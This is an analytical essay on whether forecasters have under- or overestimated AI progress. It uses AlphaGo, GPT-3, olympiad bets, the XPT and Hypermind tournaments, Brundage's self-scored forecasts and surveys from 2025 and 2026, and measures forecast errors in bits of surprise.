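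Hardware also inflated the chess jump. Grace found that the rating list had moved to faster computers at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the move. A comparison that adjusts for AlphaGo's hardware should therefore adjust the chess record too.

Yudkowsky disputed that AlphaGo was close to trend. He argued, in a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo contained little innovation compared with earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. Both can be right, because AlphaGo was several years ahead of other Go programs but much closer to them on equal hardware.

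### One dan a year from 2014

A forecaster in 2014 could have used Grace's rate of one stone a year without knowing anything about DeepMind. The best program then was arguably Crazy Stone, which beat Norimoto Yoda, a 9-dan professional, in March 2014 with a four-stone handicap. Taken at face value, that result put it four stones behind a 9-dan, so at one stone a year it would have drawn level in March 2018, two years after AlphaGo beat Lee.

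Fan Hui, a 2-dan, was about two and a third stones weaker than a 9-dan by the rule of thumb for professional grades. Crazy Stone therefore had to gain only one and two-thirds stones to reach him, which would take 20 months. That gives a forecast of November 2015, and AlphaGo beat him a month earlier, in October.

This accuracy depends on the starting point. One game is weak evidence of a program's strength, because a program six stones weaker than its opponent will sometimes win with a four-stone handicap.

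| Crazy Stone's gap to a 9-dan in March 2014 | Reaches Fan Hui's level | Reaches a 9-dan's level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stones | November 2014 | March 2017 |
| 4 stones | November 2015 | March 2018 |
| 6 stones | November 2017 | March 2020 |

The rate was uncertain too. Crazy Stone had also needed four stones to beat Yoshio Ishida in 2013, so a line through its two wins is flat and never reaches professional level. If programs gained half a stone a year from the four-stone gap, the predicted dates would be July 2017 and March 2022. Coulom's "maybe ten years" would be right for a 9-dan opponent if programs gained only 0.4 stones a year. Bostrom used the full rate of one dan a year and still got about a decade, which implies the world champion was about ten dan ahead.

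Hardware could change the date even more. By Grace's figures, it added about half a stone a year. If computing power doubled every two years, each doubling added one stone, or about 100 Elo points. Eight extra doublings, roughly the difference between DeepMind's smallest and largest machines, would then add eight stones. At AlphaGo's lower rate of 43 points per doubling, they would add about three and a half.

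By either figure, a program could have reached 9-dan level before the end of 2014. This is surely too generous, because in Grace's data a program gains less when it is spread over many separate computers. Brundage wished someone had tried running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster of AlphaGo's size. Still, the same trend gives 2014 or 2018 depending on whether someone pays for the extra hardware, and the history of Go programs gave no indication of whether anyone would.

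On the four-stone line from 2014, AlphaGo's win over Fan was on time and its win over Lee was two years early. The Metaculus crowd, however, was three times as surprised by the news of the win over Fan as by the win over Lee. By March 2016, the crowd knew how strong AlphaGo already was, which the line doesn't take into account. AlphaGo's 5–0 score against Fan also suggests that it was already stronger than him in October, and so ahead of the line.

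### GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank

The case that GPT-3 was on trend rests mostly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. As the model reads, it gives a probability to each possible next word. The word that actually follows then carries a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, the same quantity that measures a forecaster's surprise. If the average surprise over the whole text is *S* bits, then

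perplexity = 2^*S*

A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Researchers have long measured perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text mostly from newspaper articles. GPT-2 scored 35.8 and GPT-3 scored 20.5, so the average surprise per word fell from 5.16 bits to 4.36.

In the comments under the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Matthew Barnett, who wrote forecasting questions for Metaculus, posted a chart of the best Penn Treebank scores over time. GPT-3, the last point on the chart, was somewhat ahead of the trend. Barnett estimated that ordinary progress would have taken another one or two years to reach its score, a lead he didn't find "all that impressive". GPT-3 appeared 15 months after GPT-2. If GPT-2 was on the trend, OpenAI made between 27 and 39 months of ordinary progress in those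 15 months.

GPT-3 was ahead of the trend over time because OpenAI built a model ten times as large as its nearest rival only a few months after that rival appeared. It was not ahead of trends based on model size, such as OpenAI's scaling formula. As with AlphaGo, a forecaster could more easily have estimated what a given amount of computing would achieve than when somebody would pay for it.

### Gwern's reply

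Barnett also suggested that GPT-3 had attracted so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing. He withdrew the word "marketing" after Gwern pointed out that the company had released the paper without even a tweet. Gwern's objections to the chart were more serious.

He first argued that the trend was not bound to continue, writing, "Trends happen, until they stop." In his view, progress is a stack of S-shaped curves, with each new method improving slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off. The overall trend stays straight only if somebody finds the next method in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) illustrates this with the technology industry, where personal computers, smartphones and then newer products each kept total profits growing after the previous one had matured. A person who says the latest product "only continued the trend"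 overlooks that the trend would have ended without it.

Gwern applied this to Go. He wrote that someone can draw a line through the ratings of Monte Carlo tree search programs and find AlphaGo on it, but that progress with tree search had stalled. Even in 2021, programs that used only tree search did not come near human champions. The years before AlphaGo partly support him, since Crazy Stone needed the same handicap in 2013 and 2014 and Brundage noted a slowdown. But Facebook's program and a new version of Zen improved quickly in late 2015 and early 2016, when they too added neural networks. DeepMind was therefore not alone in using the method that revived the trend, though it had published the strongest early version.

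A commenter called awenonian raised a problem with Gwern's account. If new methods arrive independently of old ones, a powerful method should sometimes come before a weaker one and push the line up sharply. This rarely seems to happen, so progress may be more continuous than separate curves suggest. The commenter then suggested a possible answer, that methods may depend on shared conditions such as available computing power, so strong ones can't arrive much earlier.

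Gwern's second objection was that perplexity doesn't show which abilities a model will have. A forecaster could not have known from the scores that a model at one level would be useful and a slightly worse one would be a toy. Gwern wrote that even OpenAI's researchers, who had faith in scaling, could not have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with an imaginary AI whose perplexity falls steadily by one point a year, but which goes from useless at 80 to able to take over the world at 79.

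Gwern acknowledged that this objection is much stronger for GPT-3 than for AlphaGo. A Go program's purpose is to win games, and its rating measures that. But he wrote that only information theorists care about a language model's perplexity for its own sake.

He then asked whether Barnett could link to anyone saying in 2018 that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would behave as GPT-2 did, and that one about ten times larger would learn tasks from a few examples. Barnett answered "No". He said this was a far more specific question than whether language models would reach GPT-3's measured score, and that people seldom make such specific forecasts about anything.

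Yudkowsky came closest to naming such a person. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, because Amodei had "clearly called it in advance", but did not quote Amodei or give a date.

### The case for extrapolating anyway

Barnett answered Gwern's demand for a record of forecasts by arguing that the lack of a correct forecast counts against a theory only if its supporters made wrong ones. He had seen nobody who favoured trend lines call GPT-3's abilities impossible or very unlikely. If the theory is that trends generally continue, a trend that continued is evidence for it.

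Edouard Harris, another commenter, also knew of no failed forecasts. He found it more telling that there were no forecasts at all. He reasoned that predicting a model's abilities from its size would be a very valuable skill, and inferred that people hadn't made such predictions because they were too hard. He allowed that OpenAI might be an exception, since it had bet a great deal of money on larger models gaining new abilities. But OpenAI could make that bet without knowing which abilities would appear, because it required only that larger models be more capable in general.

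Barnett's defence shows that GPT-3 didn't refute the people who trusted trend lines, but it can't show that they foresaw GPT-3, because their method gave no prediction about the abilities that appeared.

A second reply was that forecasters can look beyond perplexity to scores on particular tasks, which researchers also track. One commenter expected most of these scores to rise fairly smoothly as perplexity falls. The commenter cited a paper on a Google chatbot, in which people's ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. The commenter allowed that some abilities, possibly including arithmetic, don't follow this pattern. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, written after GPT-3, projects benchmark scores for larger models to estimate when they might do economically useful work.

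Tamay Besiroglu asked why Gwern considered lines through performance scores meaningless when he was happy to draw straight lines against computing power. The objection was reasonable, because Gwern's case for larger models rested on smooth curves of that sort. But he had relied on them to predict that models would improve, a much weaker claim than predicting what they would be able to do.

Some early evidence on the dispute came from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 language tasks that Google and OpenAI were assembling. The commenter RomanS reported preliminary results presented at a workshop. The average score rose slowly and steadily as models grew to about ten billion parameters, and then much faster. Scores on some tasks jumped from almost nothing to nearly human level. Another commenter thought the average might just be following an S-shape, as a score confined between 0 and 1 tends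 to do. The results support Gwern's view on individual tasks, because a forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller models would have missed the jumps.

Harris explained how such a jump can happen even when the underlying curve is smooth. An ability like arithmetic may improve steadily over some range of model sizes, but laboratories build models at only a few sizes. If one model is just below that range and the next is well inside it, the ability seems to appear all at once. OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3, but the second largest had 13 billion parameters and the full model had 175 billion, and much of the improvement in arithmetic came between those two sizes.

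### What a fair test needs

A trend line can show that a result was predictable only if the measure was chosen before the result was known. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) first claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing, then corrected the claim. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in accuracy must shrink as programs approach it. On a logarithmic scale of errors, progress was roughly linear from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. Grace had warned that progress which is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about arguments after the fact, writing that somebody can always draw a straight line "once they know which graph to draw".

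The forecaster also needs a threshold that connects the measure to the event. Vaniver, commenting under Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, described a chart of Go programs' ratings with a horizontal line at the level of human professionals. Programs start beating professionals where the trend crosses that line, so a smooth trend predicts a sudden event.

Barnett's chart has no such line for few-shot learning or for anything else that impressed people about GPT-3. Even human performance was hard to mark on it, because a commonly cited human perplexity of 12 came from a different collection of text. Another commenter compared perplexity with the density of transistors on a chip, from which people could predict that computing would become extremely cheap but not at what density somebody would make an iPhone.

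Finally, the forecast needs a date. Yamashita's met all of these requirements, since he extended the trend in Go programs' ranks to a superhuman level and got 2015. Barnett's chart already included GPT-3 when he drew it. It can show that GPT-3's perplexity was predictable to within a year or two, but not whether anyone in 2018 would have picked that measure or known what the score would mean.

In the same discussion, Christiano made a forecast that tests his own method. He said he would predict progress in automated theorem proving by drawing "straight-ish lines" through results like those in an OpenAI paper on the subject. He guessed, with what he said was almost no thought, that in five years programs would solve 10% of the problems on the olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and one type of inequality. The organisers choose each contest's six problems from this shortlist.

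Less than four years later, two AI systems each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest. The contest includes only some of the shortlisted problems, but 10% was almost certainly far too low. Christiano had warned that the trend was too new for anyone to extrapolate that far, and that he was guessing how much easy progress remained.

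## Do these three cases show that forecasters are too slow about AI?

Christiano's guess about the olympiad shortlist was almost certainly too low, and forecasts like it can give the impression that forecasters generally underestimate how fast AI will progress. The table shows the recorded odds for all three results as bits of surprise, where a probability of 50% gives 1 bit and each halving adds another.

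| Date of forecast | Who | Event | Chance given | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 27 January 2016 | Metaculus crowd | A program beats a Go professional in 2016 | 27–30% | 1.7–1.9 |
| 8 March 2016 | Good Judgment Open and Metaculus crowds | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 64–65% | 0.6 |
| Before 28 May 2020 | Nobody on record | What GPT-3 could do | None | No odds to score |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | Ability to win olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | 16% | 2.6 |
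| November 2021 | Christiano | An AI wins gold at a 2022–2025 contest | 8% | 3.6 |
| By October 2022 | XPT domain experts | An AI wins gold, 2025 result | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| By October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | Same | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| 12 July 2025 | Manifold traders | An AI wins gold by the end of 2025 | 45% | 1.2 |

The forecasts in the table looked different distances ahead. The crowds that gave AlphaGo 65% were forecasting a match that began the next day, while the XPT's superforecasters were looking almost three years ahead. The olympiad result was a surprise of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters but 1.2 bits for the Manifold traders, who were forecasting three days before the olympiad. The table therefore doesn't show that people became worse at forecasting AI between 2016 and 2022.

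Even a perfect forecaster is sometimes surprised. If someone's forecasts of *p* come true a fraction *p* of the time, their average surprise is

expected surprise = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

For an event given a 65% chance, the expected surprise is 0.93 bits, and AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol surprised the crowds by less than that. At 2.3% the expected surprise is 0.16 bits, but the olympiad gold surprised the superforecasters by 5.4 bits. One event proves little, but a bias would show up as more surprise than expected over many questions.

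### The problem of famous cases

AlphaGo and GPT-3 became famous partly because they surprised people, so they are a poor sample for measuring how often AI surprises people. Suppose forecasters gave 8% to each of 100 milestones and had the odds exactly right. About eight would happen. Someone who wrote a history of those eight would find 3.6 bits of surprise for each one and conclude that forecasters were far too slow. Few people would write about the 92 that didn't happen.

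The olympiad is less open to this objection because the question was chosen before anyone knew the answer. Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on it in 2021, and the XPT's organisers put it in their tournament in 2022. But if no AI had won gold by the end of 2025, hardly anyone would now bring up the bet. A fair test needs questions that are chosen in advance and scored whatever the answer.

### The other AI questions in the XPT

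By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had answers. Three of those were about the best score any AI would reach on a language benchmark. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability that each group had given to what happened.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
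|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| MMLU | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| QuALITY | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Without the olympiad, the averages rise only to 30% and 12%, so both groups expected AI to progress too slowly even on the questions that get little attention now.

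Three benchmarks are a small sample, though. If the figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many such questions. On three independent questions, that forecaster's figures would all be 20.1% or lower, as the superforecasters' were, less than 1% of the time. They would all be 43.5% or lower, as the domain experts' were, about 8% of the time. Bad luck could therefore explain the domain experts' results, but probably not the superforecasters'. The three questions were not independent, however, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores, so the evidence against the superforecasters is weaker than it would be if they were.

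The participants were not slow about technology in general, since they overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the domain experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about the subjects they work on.

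The tournament also compared people with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

This finding doesn't prove that trend lines predict AI better than people do. It covers all 38 questions, not only those about AI, and the rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The best score on MATH rose from about 7% to 50% around the time the tournament began, so the no-change rule would have predicted either 7% or 50%, depending on which score it started from.

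### Two years of Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt's Hypermind contest also fixed its four benchmarks before anyone knew the scores. The crowd forecast that the top score on MATH would be 12.7% in June 2022, and it was 50.3%. On MMLU, the crowd forecast 57.1% and the best system scored 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower on classifying small images altered to fool the program.

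The MATH result depended on a coincidence, as Steinhardt pointed out in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3%, came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecast came due. The best score before it was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the contest's most famous miss would have counted as evidence that forecasters expect too much.

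Longer-range forecasts are less sensitive to a single day, and they were too low as well. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026. They gave roughly a one in four chance that the best system would score above 50.3% even four years later.

The MMLU miss happened partly because Hypermind limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the result if the site had allowed a wider range. Another commenter suggested that forecasters could have looked at how quickly scores usually rise after researchers publish a new benchmark. On the LAMBADA benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what happened on MATH. The commenter suggested this after the result, but the LAMBADA figures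 were already available when forecasters made their predictions.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2023, which he evaluated in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so it was slightly lower than he expected. The best MMLU score was at his 66th percentile, slightly higher than he expected. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar to his and, he judged, a little better.

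He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed changes likely to raise the MATH score, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and most of them happened. He had forgotten that a larger model usually learns from more text, which raises scores, and that the next record-holder might have less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva. That model trained on 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of mathematical material, against Minerva's 26 billion. The two omissions pushed his forecast in opposite directions, which may have made it more accurate.

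Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH that year but were again far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly warned them and had estimated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%. This looks like a real error rather than bad luck, since the information needed to correct it was public.

Some of the relevant information wasn't public. One person who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT didn't answer the MMLU questions because he had known GPT-4's score for many months before OpenAI announced it. Forecasters outside the labs were estimating the chance of something that had already happened, as they had been when AlphaGo secretly beat Fan Hui.

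Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus first, then the XPT's AI experts, then the XPT's superforecasters and Hypermind. He could not yet score the XPT directly, because its benchmark questions concerned 2024 and 2030, so he compared its forecasts with what Metaculus expected in August 2023. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed a level that the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance of being passed. It gave a 30% chance that the score would exceed the AI experts' equivalent level. In the XPT's opening round, the superforecasters had given a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55%, just after Minerva had reached 50%. Steinhardt thought that some of them may have run out of time or not heard the news, in which case their error came from missing a result rather than misjudging the trend.

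Later summaries oversimplify the contest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes both AI experts and superforecasters as having systematically underestimated progress, and machine-learning researchers as having improved by the second year. But the researchers' first-year "forecasts" were mostly Steinhardt's impressions from hallway conversations. One person, for example, had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. In the second year, researchers wrote down probabilities and had some incentive to be right. Steinhardt thought this extra effort explained part of the difference, and that researchers willing to register forecasts may also be better at forecasting.

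### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Miles Brundage, who had calculated how much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware, published forecasts about AI at the start of 2017 and scored them a year later. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) called the results a "mixed bag". His Brier score was 0.22, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

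All of his errors were overestimates of progress. He had given a 70% chance each to a program greatly exceeding human scores on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and to an impressive advance in transferring skills between tasks. He had given a 60% chance each to speech recognition being essentially solved and to a program that used deep learning finishing in the top three of an annual StarCraft competition, where the best such program came fourth.

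His record was better than it sounds. His calculation includes 12 forecasts, one of which he had said should not count, and without that one his score is 0.21. His probabilities for the other 11 add up to 7.75, which means he expected about eight to come true, and seven did. He was therefore close to well calibrated, though 11 forecasts are few and two of them overlapped.

Some of Brundage's forecasts succeeded because of hardware, as had happened with AlphaGo. He gave an 80% chance that the best program's median score across several dozen Atari games would be between 300% and 500% of a professional tester's. Ape-X reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier programs. The best program with computing power comparable to theirs reached 223%. Marc Bellemare, a researcher who helped Brundage assess the forecasts, thought all three of Brundage's predictions about Atari scores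 would have failed on equal hardware.

Brundage also noticed that the form of his questions made overestimates of progress more likely. A forecast that a program will be superhuman by December can be wrong only if progress is too slow. The olympiad questions had the opposite bias, because someone who gives a gold medal a 2.3% chance can be badly surprised only if AI does better than expected. Whether forecasters look too slow or too hasty will therefore depend on whether the milestones chosen were considered unlikely or likely.

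Some other forecasts of rapid progress have also been too fast. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly, was ahead of actual progress, according to its writers' later grading. On Metaculus, the median forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred.

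The Metaculus date is the hardest of these to interpret. If people think an event has the same chance of happening every year, their median date moves back by a year for every year it doesn't happen, even though they haven't changed their minds about AI. Only a delay longer than the time that has passed means they now expect slower progress. The event has not happened, so nobody can yet say whether the earlier or the later date was closer.

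### Forecasts since 2025

In a survey, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median of 421 answers with what happened. The starting values in the table include the scores of o3, which OpenAI announced shortly before most of the forecasts.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
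|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
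| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents' forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The respondents also expected unusually fast AI progress. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this before 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but were no more accurate. The survey shows that people could forecast benchmarks well in 2025, but not that a typical expert would have.

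Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. In late 2025 the institute asked panelists about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

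AI had apparently covered five years of expected progress in weeks, but a reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. A model that can solve 20% of such problems on average will get at least five out of 15 right about one time in six. The experts' forecasts were probably still too low, but the 33% score exaggerates by how much.

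In spring 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The measure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and less than half an hour below the other two, with seven months of the year left.

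The superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. They thought AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts said 2030. In the XPT, superforecasters had given all four AI results lower odds than experts had.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one writer reports a similar experience. The writer made predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March the one about task length already looked too cautious. The prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year also seemed to have failed, but it was harder to judge than the writer had assumed.

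The direction in which panels revise their forecasts is also informative. If forecasters are using all the evidence they have, they should revise towards faster progress about as often as towards slower progress, because a change they could foresee should already be in their forecast. The median date for an AI olympiad gold moved earlier every year from 2021 to 2024. LEAP asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, and a single revision may only reflect an eventful nine months.

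### Benchmarks and wider effects

Many of these errors fit the rule that forecasters expect test scores to rise too slowly and AI's effects on the world to arrive too quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly suggested that models become impressive as quickly as optimists expect, but useful only as quickly as sceptics expect. In the 2025 survey, some respondents thought that job losses and safety worries would make technology a leading public concern, and the median forecast of that concern was about three times too high. Brundage's errors about speech recognition and transferring skills also concerned performance outside familiar conditions.

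Revenue is an exception. The same respondents expected the three companies' combined annualized revenue to reach $16 billion, about half of the actual figure. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. They also underestimated growth. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it rose about 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

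They also underestimated a risk, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from "medium" to "high" in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, which amounts to 1.7 bits of surprise. Many had argued that a model would struggle to invent new threats, but the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and OpenAI raised it for that reason.

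Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on AI's wider effects because there is less good data to extrapolate from. That fits Brundage's finding that his forecasts based on trends beat those based on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a field seemed. But a lack of good data would explain large errors in either direction, and doesn't explain why benchmark forecasts were so often too low.

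One possible reason is that a benchmark question usually asks for the best score by any system, so a single team can raise the figure suddenly, as happened with Minerva on MATH, and slower laboratories can't lower it. Public concern and the amount of carbon captured depend on what many people and companies do. Companies also work directly on the benchmarks that forecasters ask about. Revenue doesn't fit this explanation neatly, though in 2025 it depended on only three companies.

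The XPT offers one check on whether accuracy about benchmarks and other near-term questions carries over to larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy on the 38 questions with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. The participants who had been most accurate by 2025 were about as alarmed as the least accurate.
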